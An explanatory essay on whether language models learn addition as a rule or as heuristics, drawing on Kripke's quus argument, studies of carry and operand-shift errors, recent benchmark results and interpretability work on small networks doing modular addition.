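# What arithmetic failures reveal about whether trained models learn rules or heuristics

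## What would it mean for a model to have learned addition as a rule?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue text. Such models solve graduate-level problems in mathematics, but they have also made mistakes in sums that a schoolchild can do on paper. These mistakes interest researchers because addition has a single exact rule, and anyone can generate as many test sums as they like and check each answer with certainty. Researchers can therefore test whether a network trained on finitely many examples has learned the rule or something that only agrees with it on familiar numbers. A rule, in this sense, is a procedure that gives the right result for every input of its kind, including inputs unlike those in training.

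Developers train a model's values in a similar way. They use finite sets of examples to teach it to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests, and they hope it will behave the same way in situations the training data didn't cover. It is harder to tell whether the model has learned a principle or a surface pattern here than in arithmetic, because there is no answer key to check its honesty against.

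### How a model produces an answer

A separate program cuts text into units called tokens before a language model processes it. Depending on the program, the number 48213 may become five single-digit tokens or two larger ones, 482 and 13. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. When the model must write the last digit of a sum, for example, attention can fetch the last digits of the two operands (the numbers being added). The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and can combine what attention has fetched. The network also needs a positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. After the last layer, the network outputs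 a probability for every possible next token. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins. A model that writes "834" one digit at a time therefore needs three passes and must output the 8 first.

A network's weights, which number in the billions in a large model, determine what each layer does. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them a little to make the token that actually comes next in each example more likely. Nobody writes an addition procedure into the network. Researchers test what it has learned on sums that they kept out of training. If those sums come from the same range as the training sums, a high score shows that the network has done more than store question-and-answer pairs. It doesn't show how well the network does out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically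 from the training examples, such as numbers twice as long.

### Column addition and its 200 cases

To add 478 and 356, we start with the units column, where 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834.

Every column follows the same local rule. The digits *a* and *b* and the incoming carry *c* add up to *s* = *a* + *b* + *c*. The output digit is the remainder when *s* is divided by 10, and the outgoing carry is 1 if *s* is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The carry never exceeds 1 because *s* is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. With ten possible values for each digit and two for the carry, the rule covers 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases.

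Addition requires only a table of those 200 cases and a procedure for applying it repeatedly. The procedure is to line up the digits by place value, start at the right with a carry of 0, apply the table to each column, and pass the carry one column to the left until no columns remain, then write down any final carry. The same table and procedure work for numbers of any length, whereas no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of the nearly 10⁴⁰ different pairs of 20-digit numbers.

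Carrying is the difficult part of addition because a carry can pass from one column to the next across the whole number. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44445 + 55555 is 100000, so a change of one in the units column changes every digit of the answer. As *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) points out, language models write from left to right while the standard method works from right to left, so a model that answers directly must work out the leading digit before it has written any of the columns that digit may depend on.

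### Memorization, heuristics and algorithms

A network could get sums right by memorizing particular pairs and their answers, or by running the algorithm just described. It could also use any of a wide range of heuristics that fall between the two. These are partial patterns that help produce the right answer on some inputs but may fail on others.

*The Lookahead Limitation* gives a good example of a shortcut that predicts whether a column receives a carry by using only the column immediately to its right. If the digits there sum to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they sum to 10 or more, there is one. If they sum to exactly 9, the carry depends on columns further right. With random digits, that happens in about one column in ten, so the shortcut is inconclusive somewhere in roughly a fifth of three-digit sums and about 86 percent of 20-digit sums. A network that relied on it would look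 competent on short numbers and get steadily worse on longer ones, but no single answer would show that it was using the shortcut.

*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models learn arithmetic through shortcuts, small mappings from a few input digits to one output digit, and that they learn the simplest ones first. Researchers usually call a large collection of these shortcuts a "bag of heuristics", a phrase from the full title of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Other researchers find more structured, step-by-step processing, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the choice between the two accounts as an open question.

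The three possibilities lead to different expectations.

| | Longer numbers | Swapped operands | Digits replaced by new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Fails on any pair not stored | Fails unless both orders are stored | Fails |
| Heuristics | Works where the patterns still apply, with errors in particular kinds of sum | May succeed in one order and fail in the other | Fails if the patterns depend on the familiar digits |
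| Algorithm | Works until memory or precision runs out | Same answer in both orders | Works, if the system can translate the symbols |

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested expectations like these on 100,000 sums of numbers below 2⁶⁴. They included every pair in both orders, and for a subset they replaced the ten digits with arbitrary letters. Some models got one order right and the other wrong in up to a fifth of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.8 percent on ordinary digits to 7.5 percent on letters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the size of these gaps is still informative.

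Yan and colleagues interpret this as pattern matching without a rule. The results with swapped operands support that interpretation fairly well, since 38 + 51 and 51 + 38 are the same task. The results with letters support it less well, because the model has to decode the letters before it can add, and one of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B, scored under 1 percent on the mapping alone. *Semantic Deception* (2025) uses a similar design, in which the model must translate a short sum out of invented symbols before computing it. In both designs, a wrong answer may come from a translation error rather than a failure to add.

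### The quus problem

However many sums a network has seen, they stop somewhere. The philosopher Saul Kripke built a well-known argument on this fact in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), presenting it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now meets 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

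*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both below 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Real people have added numbers larger than 57, but each person has a largest number they have added so far, and the sceptic can move the threshold just above it.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and grants the speaker a perfect memory and full access to her own past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic demands a fact about her that made it true that she meant plus, and that also shows why she *ought* to answer 125.

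An obvious candidate is the method she learned, which is to add in columns and carry. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* lists this reply in a short outline of the argument. Kripke's sceptic answers that she has used the words describing any such method only finitely many times, so their meaning is open to the same doubt. If she says that adding means counting two heaps together, perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. In column addition, she could have gone through all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so the table itself leaves little room for doubt. But the instruction to go on until no columns remain is still open to doubt, because her past sums fit equally well with going on for at most twenty columns and then writing 5.

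Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the speaker's past sums. If a network has trained on numbers of up to six digits, a function that adds those correctly and outputs nonsense for longer ones fits the data exactly as well as addition does. On their view, testing the network on seven-digit sums helps only a little, since it makes a finite record slightly longer. Nobody has met a person who computes quus instead of addition, but networks that behave this way are easy to produce. In the experiments of Barman and colleagues, models were nearly perfect within their training lengths, but their accuracy collapsed a few digits beyond them.

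### What the replies to Kripke offer

One reply is that the speaker meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for her to take in during a lifetime, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a woman who never carries and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions fix what she means, her answer is correct, because she means a function other than addition. Kripke finally objects that a disposition describes what someone will do but not what she should do.

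Simon Blackburn answered the point about finitude by comparing a disposition to add with the fragility of a glass. A glass would be fragile on Alpha Centauri even though it will never go there, so a disposition can extend to cases that will never arise. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change in its nature, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add numbers of unlimited length. Barman and colleagues apply the sceptical problem to networks. Even if training has given a network a disposition to add, the sceptic will ask how anyone knows that it is a plus-disposition and not a quus-disposition. Good performance on familiar inputs does not justify assuming that unfamiliar ones will follow the same pattern.

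Another reply is that some functions are better candidates than others. David Lewis argued that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because it means doing something different when the numbers get big, whereas adding means going on in the same way. The machine-learning counterpart is inductive bias, which is anything in a learner's design or training that favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. Barman and colleagues ask where such a bias would enter. Theorists have shown that someone could in principle program a transformer to carry out any computable procedure, but it does not follow that training will find that procedure.

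That seems right, though the reply is then more convincing for networks than for people. A standard objection to Lewis is that a speaker knows what she means without working out which hypothesis is simplest. This objection doesn't apply to networks, because nobody needs a network to have that kind of self-knowledge. Experiments can determine whether a network's design and training favour plus over quus.

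Barman and colleagues also consider learning in the limit, a formal theory of how a learner's guesses settle as examples accumulate. A learner can start by assuming that a universal claim is true and give it up at the first counterexample, so it changes its mind at most once. They object that the theory assumes the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the domain grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.

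Kripke accepts that no fact about the speaker settles whether she means plus. We say that she does because her answers agree with ours often enough, and because other people will correct her when they don't. Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are as finite as an individual's, so a whole community might be following a quus-like function. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker takes part in an open-ended practice of correction, while a model is tested on a benchmark, a fixed list of cases that people have already judged. They add that shared practice determines which answer is correct but doesn't explain what ability produces it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and argues that every standard of correctness comes from the humans in the exchange, whatever the model can do.

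For arithmetic, this last reply gives an experimenter most of what they need. People have settled that 68 + 57 is 125, and the sum of two 50-digit numbers is just as settled, but which procedure the network runs is still an open question.

### Why a network is easier to question than a speaker

Researchers can test a network in ways that no one can test Kripke's speaker. They can give it a million sums, of any length that fits its input, and start it from the same state each time. They can also copy it, read every weight, record its internal vectors during a forward pass, and change one of those vectors to see how that affects the answer.

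*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by the teacher of a university course on philosophical issues in AI, gives a practical reason to study networks' internal mechanisms. Testing children and computer chips assures us well enough that they follow a rule, even if it would not satisfy a sceptic. But test scores alone are a poor guide. OpenAI's o1-mini multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but scored 69 percent when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. A child who could do the four-digit problems would pass, although nobody would expect her to do the longer ones without a slip. With a child, we also look at the working, but a model's written working is more output, which may or may not reflect how it reached the answer.

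Kripke anticipated part of this and thought that looking inside a machine would not help. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs his argument from a 1984 lecture. Every physical machine eventually breaks down or runs out of memory, so its outputs never match an infinite function exactly. We can dismiss the wrong outputs as malfunctions only if we already know which program the machine is supposed to run. For an ordinary calculator, we know this from the designer's intentions, but we would have no way to know it for a device that "fell from the sky". *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987) replied that the usual definition of physical computation can avoid this problem without circular reasoning.

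A trained network falls somewhere between the calculator and the object from the sky. Its developers want it to add, so we know which answers are wrong. But they did not write the procedure it uses, and they can't work out what it is from their own intentions. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) expresses doubt that inspection can ever help here, because the rule for applying a word exists only in the word's use. That may be true of meaning in general, but whether a network reuses one operation in every column is a narrower question about causes, which inspecting the network can answer.

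### Three working tests

None of this refutes the sceptic, but some tests can still distinguish a rule from a heuristic in practice. The most direct is to train a model on sums up to a certain length and test it on longer ones, scoring by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. Barman and colleagues favour this test because extra digits make the problem larger without changing the rule.

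The shape of the decline in accuracy matters as much as its size. A system that runs the algorithm but makes independent errors in one column out of a thousand would get about 99 percent of 10-digit sums right, 98 percent of 20-digit sums and 96 percent of 40-digit sums. A fall from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy within a few digits of the training limit needs another explanation. Tests should also use sums well past that limit, since success one or two digits beyond it may show only that the network tolerates small changes.

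A model that has learned addition as a rule should be invariant to irrelevant changes, giving the same answer when the operands swap places or the notation changes. Failure on swapped operands is strong evidence of a heuristic, but success is weaker evidence of a rule because a shortcut that treats both operands alike will also pass. Testing with changed notation requires a separate check that the model can read the new notation.

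The remaining test is whether the network has an internal mechanism that would extend to longer numbers. Suppose a network contained twenty separate copies of the 200-case table, one for each column, with each copy passing its carry to the next. It would add 20-digit numbers perfectly and pass every check of invariance, but it would have nothing to apply to the twenty-first column. A network that reused one table for every column could give the same answers up to 20 digits. An eight-digit pocket calculator also fails on nine-digit sums, but an engineer who traces its circuits can see that it adds every digit in the same way and fails only because it has no room for more digits.

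## How well do current models do arithmetic, and what do their mistakes show?

Language models now rarely get short sums wrong, so researchers look for their mistakes in long ones. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models to add pairs of random numbers of equal length, with 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Each question ended with the instruction "Write just the answer."

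Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew for every model that had to add without running code, and most models made a noticeable share of mistakes by 20 digits. The researchers graded leniently, ignoring commas and scoring whichever string of digits in the response was closest to the right answer, so a model that gave the right sum and then rejected it still got credit. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

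The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which lets the model write a short program and read the result. Its score was nearly perfect. Some of the errors occurred because the model didn't use the tool, and others because it miscopied the program's correct result.

The instruction to write just the answer rules out visible working, but some of these systems are reasoning models, which can write intermediate steps that the user never sees. Bie and colleagues do not report whether they turned off these hidden steps, so their scores may mix direct answers with answers that followed hidden working.

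### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Most of the mistakes fall into two kinds. In an operand shift error, the model adds the two numbers with one of them shifted by one or more places. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number moves one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues computed the sums that would result from shifting either number by up to ten places. They counted a wrong answer as an operand shift error if its first six digits or more matched one of those 20 sums. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 percent of the time. They did not require a longer match because models that start on a shifted sum tend to make further mistakes in later digits.

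A close carry error is a carrying mistake in a column that totals 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. Of the two, only 10 produces a carry, so a small error in the total can change whether the model carries. The researchers found the first wrong digit in each wrong answer, reading from left to right. If that digit was one too high and the column to its right totalled 9, the model had carried when it shouldn't have. If it was one too low and the column to its right totalled 10, the model had missed a carry. For example, the units column in 11 + 19 = 30 totals 10, so any two-digit answer starting with 2 is a close carry error.

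The two kinds together account for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly shifted an operand. Some of the other mistakes were runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits. More than a third of GPT-5's mistakes fit neither kind, so any account of its errors is incomplete.

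Exact match gives both kinds of error a score of zero, even though a close carry error usually makes only a digit or two wrong and an operand shift can make nearly every digit wrong.

### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues trace this to its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It groups digits in threes from the left, leaving any remaining one or two in a shorter final token. For example, 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, where the first token represents millions, but 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78, where the same first token represents hundreds of thousands. With this grouping, a model has to use the length of the whole number to determine each token's place value.

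The rate of operand shift errors followed the same three-digit cycle in GPT-4o, which uses a similar tokenizer, and in Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's tokenizer, but its token-counting service adds one token for every three digits. The Gemini and Gemma models read digits one at a time and showed no such cycle. GPT-4o and Claude most often shifted a number by three digits, and Gemini and Gemma by one, so the typical shift was one token in both groups.

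This is good evidence that tokenization affects where the errors fall, and an earlier experiment cited by Bie and colleagues supports it. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse made GPT-4 more accurate by adding separators that forced it to group digits from the right, as people do when they write 12,345,678. But the models that use single-digit tokens made more operand shift errors overall, perhaps because keeping track of position is harder across 60 tokens than across 20.

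### The independent-error model

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of close carry errors. Suppose a language model writes every other digit correctly, but at each close carry it has the same small probability *p* of going wrong, whatever happened at the others. It gets the first close carry right with probability 1 − *p*, the first two with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *n* of them with probability

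(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

About one column in five is a close carry when the digits are random, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. A model that gets each close carry wrong 1 percent of the time would then answer 0.99¹⁵, or about 86 percent, of these sums correctly. With a 5 percent error rate, it would answer only 46 percent correctly.

| Typical length | Close carries | Correct if *p* = 1% | Correct if *p* = 5% |
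|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 75 digits | 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 100 digits | 20 | 82% | 36% |

A model can get 95 percent of the difficult columns right and still fail on more than half of long sums, so a low score on long numbers doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to add at that length.

To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose *p* for each language model so that the formula matched its overall error rate. Because they fitted *p* this way, only the position of the first error tests the formula. If errors are independent, the chance that a model gets exactly *i* close carries right before its first error is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*, which declines slowly and smoothly as *i* increases. If the model could only add up to some fixed length, its first errors would cluster at a particular place. The results often followed the smooth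 curve closely, most of all for Gemma 3 27B. At the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number, several models made fewer mistakes than the formula predicts.

Multiplication also gets harder as the number of steps grows. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured a problem's difficulty, or load, as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy was often close to zero above a load of 100, which is the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. The researchers presented the same problems as text, images and audio, and found in a separate check that the models read the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, even in conditions where they multiplied badly, so the mistakes came from the calculation. Balter and colleagues use the same formula, with the number of digit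 operations in place of close carries, to explain why accuracy should fall with load. But they didn't test where the first error falls, and a steady decline alone fits many other explanations.

### Models of late 2026

The models in *AI-rithmetic* date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do far better when they have enough tokens to work through a problem. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems. Some asked for the sum of two numbers with between 10 and 1,000 digits each, and the rest asked for the product of two numbers with between 2 and 20. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right, including those of 20-digit numbers, which have a load of up to 1,600 on Balter and colleagues' measure.

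The models made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. There were 20 sums at each length, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 37 of these 40 longest sums right. The 40 sums have 26,000 columns in total, so it gave about one wrong answer for every 8,700 columns. Its three wrong answers were complete and looked just like its correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

Five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) each solved between 149 and 199 problems. They failed mostly because they ran out of tokens on long problems. Exact-match scoring counts these unfinished answers as arithmetic mistakes, although the models might have got them right with more tokens. Running out of tokens also confirms that these models were writing long working, so the scores in this comparison are best read as results with reasoning.

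A smaller, informal test points the same way. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) tested models on seven multiplication problems, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but the comparison is unreliable because the original program rounded the expected answer. The update also doesn't specify whether the newer models could reason before answering, though the 2025 models are described as producing written working. The seven problems never change, and models may have seen some of the answers in training, such as those to 12 × 12 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789.

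Models do worse without reasoning, and their results vary more from model to model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) turned reasoning off and found that GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent of four-digit products right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7 percent.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared minimal and extended reasoning in Gemini 3 on a benchmark of basic number tasks, including addition. On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, the model scored 63.4 percent with minimal reasoning and 85.0 percent with extended reasoning, which used about 21 times as many tokens. On numbers within the normal range, extended reasoning lowered its score from 92.5 to 86.4 percent.

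Small models that add without written working still lose accuracy well before the numbers reach 30 digits. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports this for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, both as released and after further training on practice sums. The researchers then had an AI agent write new components directly into the weights of this model and a smaller one. In all ten attempts, the altered model added perfectly at every length from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent could run it only on sums of up to 12 digits. A small transformer can therefore contain a procedure for adding 30-digit numbers without written working. The original model's failures show only that training had not produced one.

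### Swapped operands and unfamiliar digits

Yan and colleagues tested models on addition, including versions with the operands swapped or the digits replaced with letters. They asked the models to think step by step before answering, so the scores belong with the results that allow written working. On ordinary digits, the leading models they tested got between 73.8 and 99.8 percent of sums right.

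The abstract reports accuracy of 7.5 percent or less on letters, but the full results include higher scores. GPT-4o fell from 93.4 percent on digits to 9.6 percent on letters, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 98.9 to 16.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 99.2 to 56.0 percent, a large drop but far from total failure.

The letter test is also fairer than it first appears, because the prompt included an addition table for the ten letters, instructions for working from right to left and two solved examples. A model could look up each pair of letters in the table without translating them into digits. Failure therefore suggests that it could not do column addition with an unfamiliar table. Some models may still have learned the procedure but failed to keep track of the symbols, especially on long sums.

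A further test reassigned the digits, so that each stood for a different one. On sums of up to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B got 85.1 percent right with ordinary digits, 55.4 percent with letters in place of digits and 1.3 percent with the reassigned digits. If the model had simply been applying the table it was given, it should have done about equally well with letters and reassigned digits. The much lower score with reassigned digits suggests that what it had learned about the usual digits interfered. People would probably find the reassigned digits harder too, but an adult with a pencil and the table seems unlikely to score near zero.

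Yan and colleagues also found that many models got worse at four to six digits, improved at eight to ten and then got worse again. The independent-error model can't produce this pattern, since extra columns only add chances to go wrong. The researchers take the pattern as a sign that models use separate heuristics for different lengths. Tokenization could also explain it in some models, as the three-digit cycle in GPT-5 shows.

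### Slips and wrong procedures

People who know how to add also make mistakes, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a rule is missing. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know about their language (competence) from what they actually say (performance), which also depends on memory and attention. The same distinction applies to arithmetic. A tired accountant who writes 13 for 9 + 5 still knows how to add, and she would probably get the sum right if she did it again.

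Other mistakes come from a wrong procedure carried out correctly. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many of children's subtraction errors are of this kind, and called the faulty procedures "bugs". In one common bug, the child always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. This gives 253 − 118 = 145 instead of 135, because the child works out 8 − 3 in the units column. The same child gets 276 − 134 right, since no column there requires borrowing. A teacher who set only problems of that sort would conclude that the child could subtract. Once she knows the bug, she can predict the exact wrong answer to a new problem, which she could not do for a slip.

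Kurt VanLehn, working with Brown, explained how such bugs arise. A child who has learned to borrow, but not from a zero, gets stuck on 103 − 45 and improvises. One child might change the 0 to a 9 but leave the 1 alone, which gives 158 instead of 58. Another might skip the borrowing. VanLehn also found that children can switch from one bug to another, sometimes within a single test. Inconsistent errors can therefore come from a gap in the procedure as well as from carelessness.

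This research suggests some ways to tell whether a model's mistake is a slip or the result of a wrong procedure. A slip should usually disappear when the model tries the same sum again, and it should not depend on features that are irrelevant to the rule. A wrong procedure should produce errors on particular sums that someone who knew the procedure could predict.

Yan and colleagues checked whether models repeat their errors by sampling ten answers, with some randomness, to each sum in both operand orders. They counted the pairs in which a model got one order right and the other wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in at least five of the ten samples for 3,232 of 50,000 pairs, but in all ten for only 6, so most of its failures were inconsistent, as slips are. For Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding figures were 5,086 and 1,771. The larger model's errors are better evidence of a heuristic,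 because chance variation can't explain such consistent failures in 1,771 pairs.

Operand shift errors look like a fault in how the model lines up digits. At least the first six digits of the answer are the correct sum of two misaligned numbers, so the model is still adding digits and carrying. But how often it misaligns them depends on whether their length is a multiple of three, which has nothing to do with addition. The errors also don't occur on every sum of a given length, so the fault is less regular than a bug in a child's arithmetic.

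Close carry errors are harder to classify. Their roughly constant rate suggests slips, but someone adding column by column has no reason to find a total of 10 harder than a total of 14, since both mean writing a digit and carrying 1. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Shape of Addition*, a study of how a small model, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the network estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

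In 478 + 356 + 299, for example, the columns to the right contribute (78 + 56 + 99) / 100 = 2.33 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 2. Wen and colleagues suppose that the network's estimate of this amount contains random noise, and their data imply a typical error of about 0.05. An error of that size would almost never push 2.33 below 2 or above 3. If the true amount were 2.02, however, the estimate would fall below 2 about a third of the time, and the hundreds digit would be one too low. The errors they observed clustered where the amount was close to a whole number, and the noise model's predictions accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in error rates.

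This connects the two studies, because when only two numbers are added, a close carry is one where the amount arriving from the right is at least 0.9 and less than 1.1. Noise in an estimated carry would therefore produce both the constant error rate and the concentration on totals of 9 and 10. Wen and colleagues emphasize that the network often holds the right information even when its answer is wrong, since they could read the correct column sum from its internal state 98.6 percent of the time. That supports the view that the network can add the digits in a column. But rounding a noisy estimate is not the rule for carrying, however often it gives the right result. On this account, the errors are random, like slips, but they result from using a heuristic.

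The explanation doesn't carry over to multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products without written working. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noise curve fitted the errors on two-digit products worse than a flat line would. When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit still had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even) 92.7 percent of the time. Chance would give 44.4 percent, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right one's parity. Missing a carry of 1 would change the parity, so that can't be the main cause of these errors. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. A collection of heuristics would contain this kind of correct partial pattern. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which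 got less than a third of the products right.

The few mistakes of the best models in late 2026 look most like slips, since they appear only in sums of numbers hundreds of digits long. But a low error rate doesn't show whether a model has learned the rule. A model could predict each carry from the four columns to the right, and guess when the two digits in each of those columns sum to 9. That happens in about one column in 10,000, so the model would have to guess only two or three times in the 40 longest sums in Mohsenvand's test. It would score about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol without having the rule. GPT-6.1 Sol may well work from right to left in its written steps and have no need to look ahead, but its score alone doesn't show this.

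Testing sums on which the shortcut and the rule give different answers would be more informative than testing more random sums. For instance, if ten neighbouring columns each sum to 9, the model in this example has to guess seven carries in a row, so it would get nearly all such sums wrong. A model that added column by column from the right would be no less accurate on them than on other sums of the same length.

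## What does a model compute internally when it adds?

Some researchers study a network's internal workings to learn which procedure it runs, because test scores alone can't settle this. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify which parts of a network carry out a task and what each part does. Their most complete results come from networks so small that they can account for nearly everything inside.

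### How a small network adds on a circle

Modular addition is addition with wraparound. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12. They trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on all the others. Each number from 0 to 112 was a single token with no digits inside it, so the input didn't show which numbers were close together.

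The network soon got every training question right but did badly on questions it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalization, known as "grokking", in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. The network places each number on a circle, with the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. Adding 113 to *a* turns the angle through *k* full circles, so *a* and *a* + 113 land on the same point. The network stores each point as two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).

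To add *b*, it needs the point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of that point:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The right-hand sides contain only products of coordinates that the network already has, and its attention and MLP layers compute these products. The network then compares the result with every possible answer *c*:

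cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

This cosine is 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and less than 1 for every other *c*. The network uses it as the score for *c* and outputs the *c* with the highest score.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. This network therefore uses five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 scores only 1.4, because two of the circles give it a negative score.

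Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the computation. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but it did slightly better than before when they removed the other frequencies instead. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons (the MLP's individual units) closely followed a single frequency.

The jump in test accuracy came at the end of a gradual change. The researchers measured how accurately the network answered its training questions without the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them made little difference, so the network must have been relying on memorized answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them reduced accuracy more and more, although the network's ordinary training and test scores barely changed. The circle method was forming alongside the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped only when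 weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights during training, removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the process as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.

The training score was perfect throughout most of this change, so it couldn't show which method the network was using. The finished network has learned a rule for its task, but the rule can't extend to longer numbers because the network has no token for 113 or any larger number.

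### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that similar networks can solve the same problem differently. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition that wraps around at 59. The network with ordinary attention learned the method described above, which they call the Clock. The other network had constant attention, so it could not vary the weight it gave each operand. It learned a method they call the Pizza.

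The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoint's coordinates are

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)].

Pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network can find the sum from the pair of opposite slices that contains the midpoint. The method works less well when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

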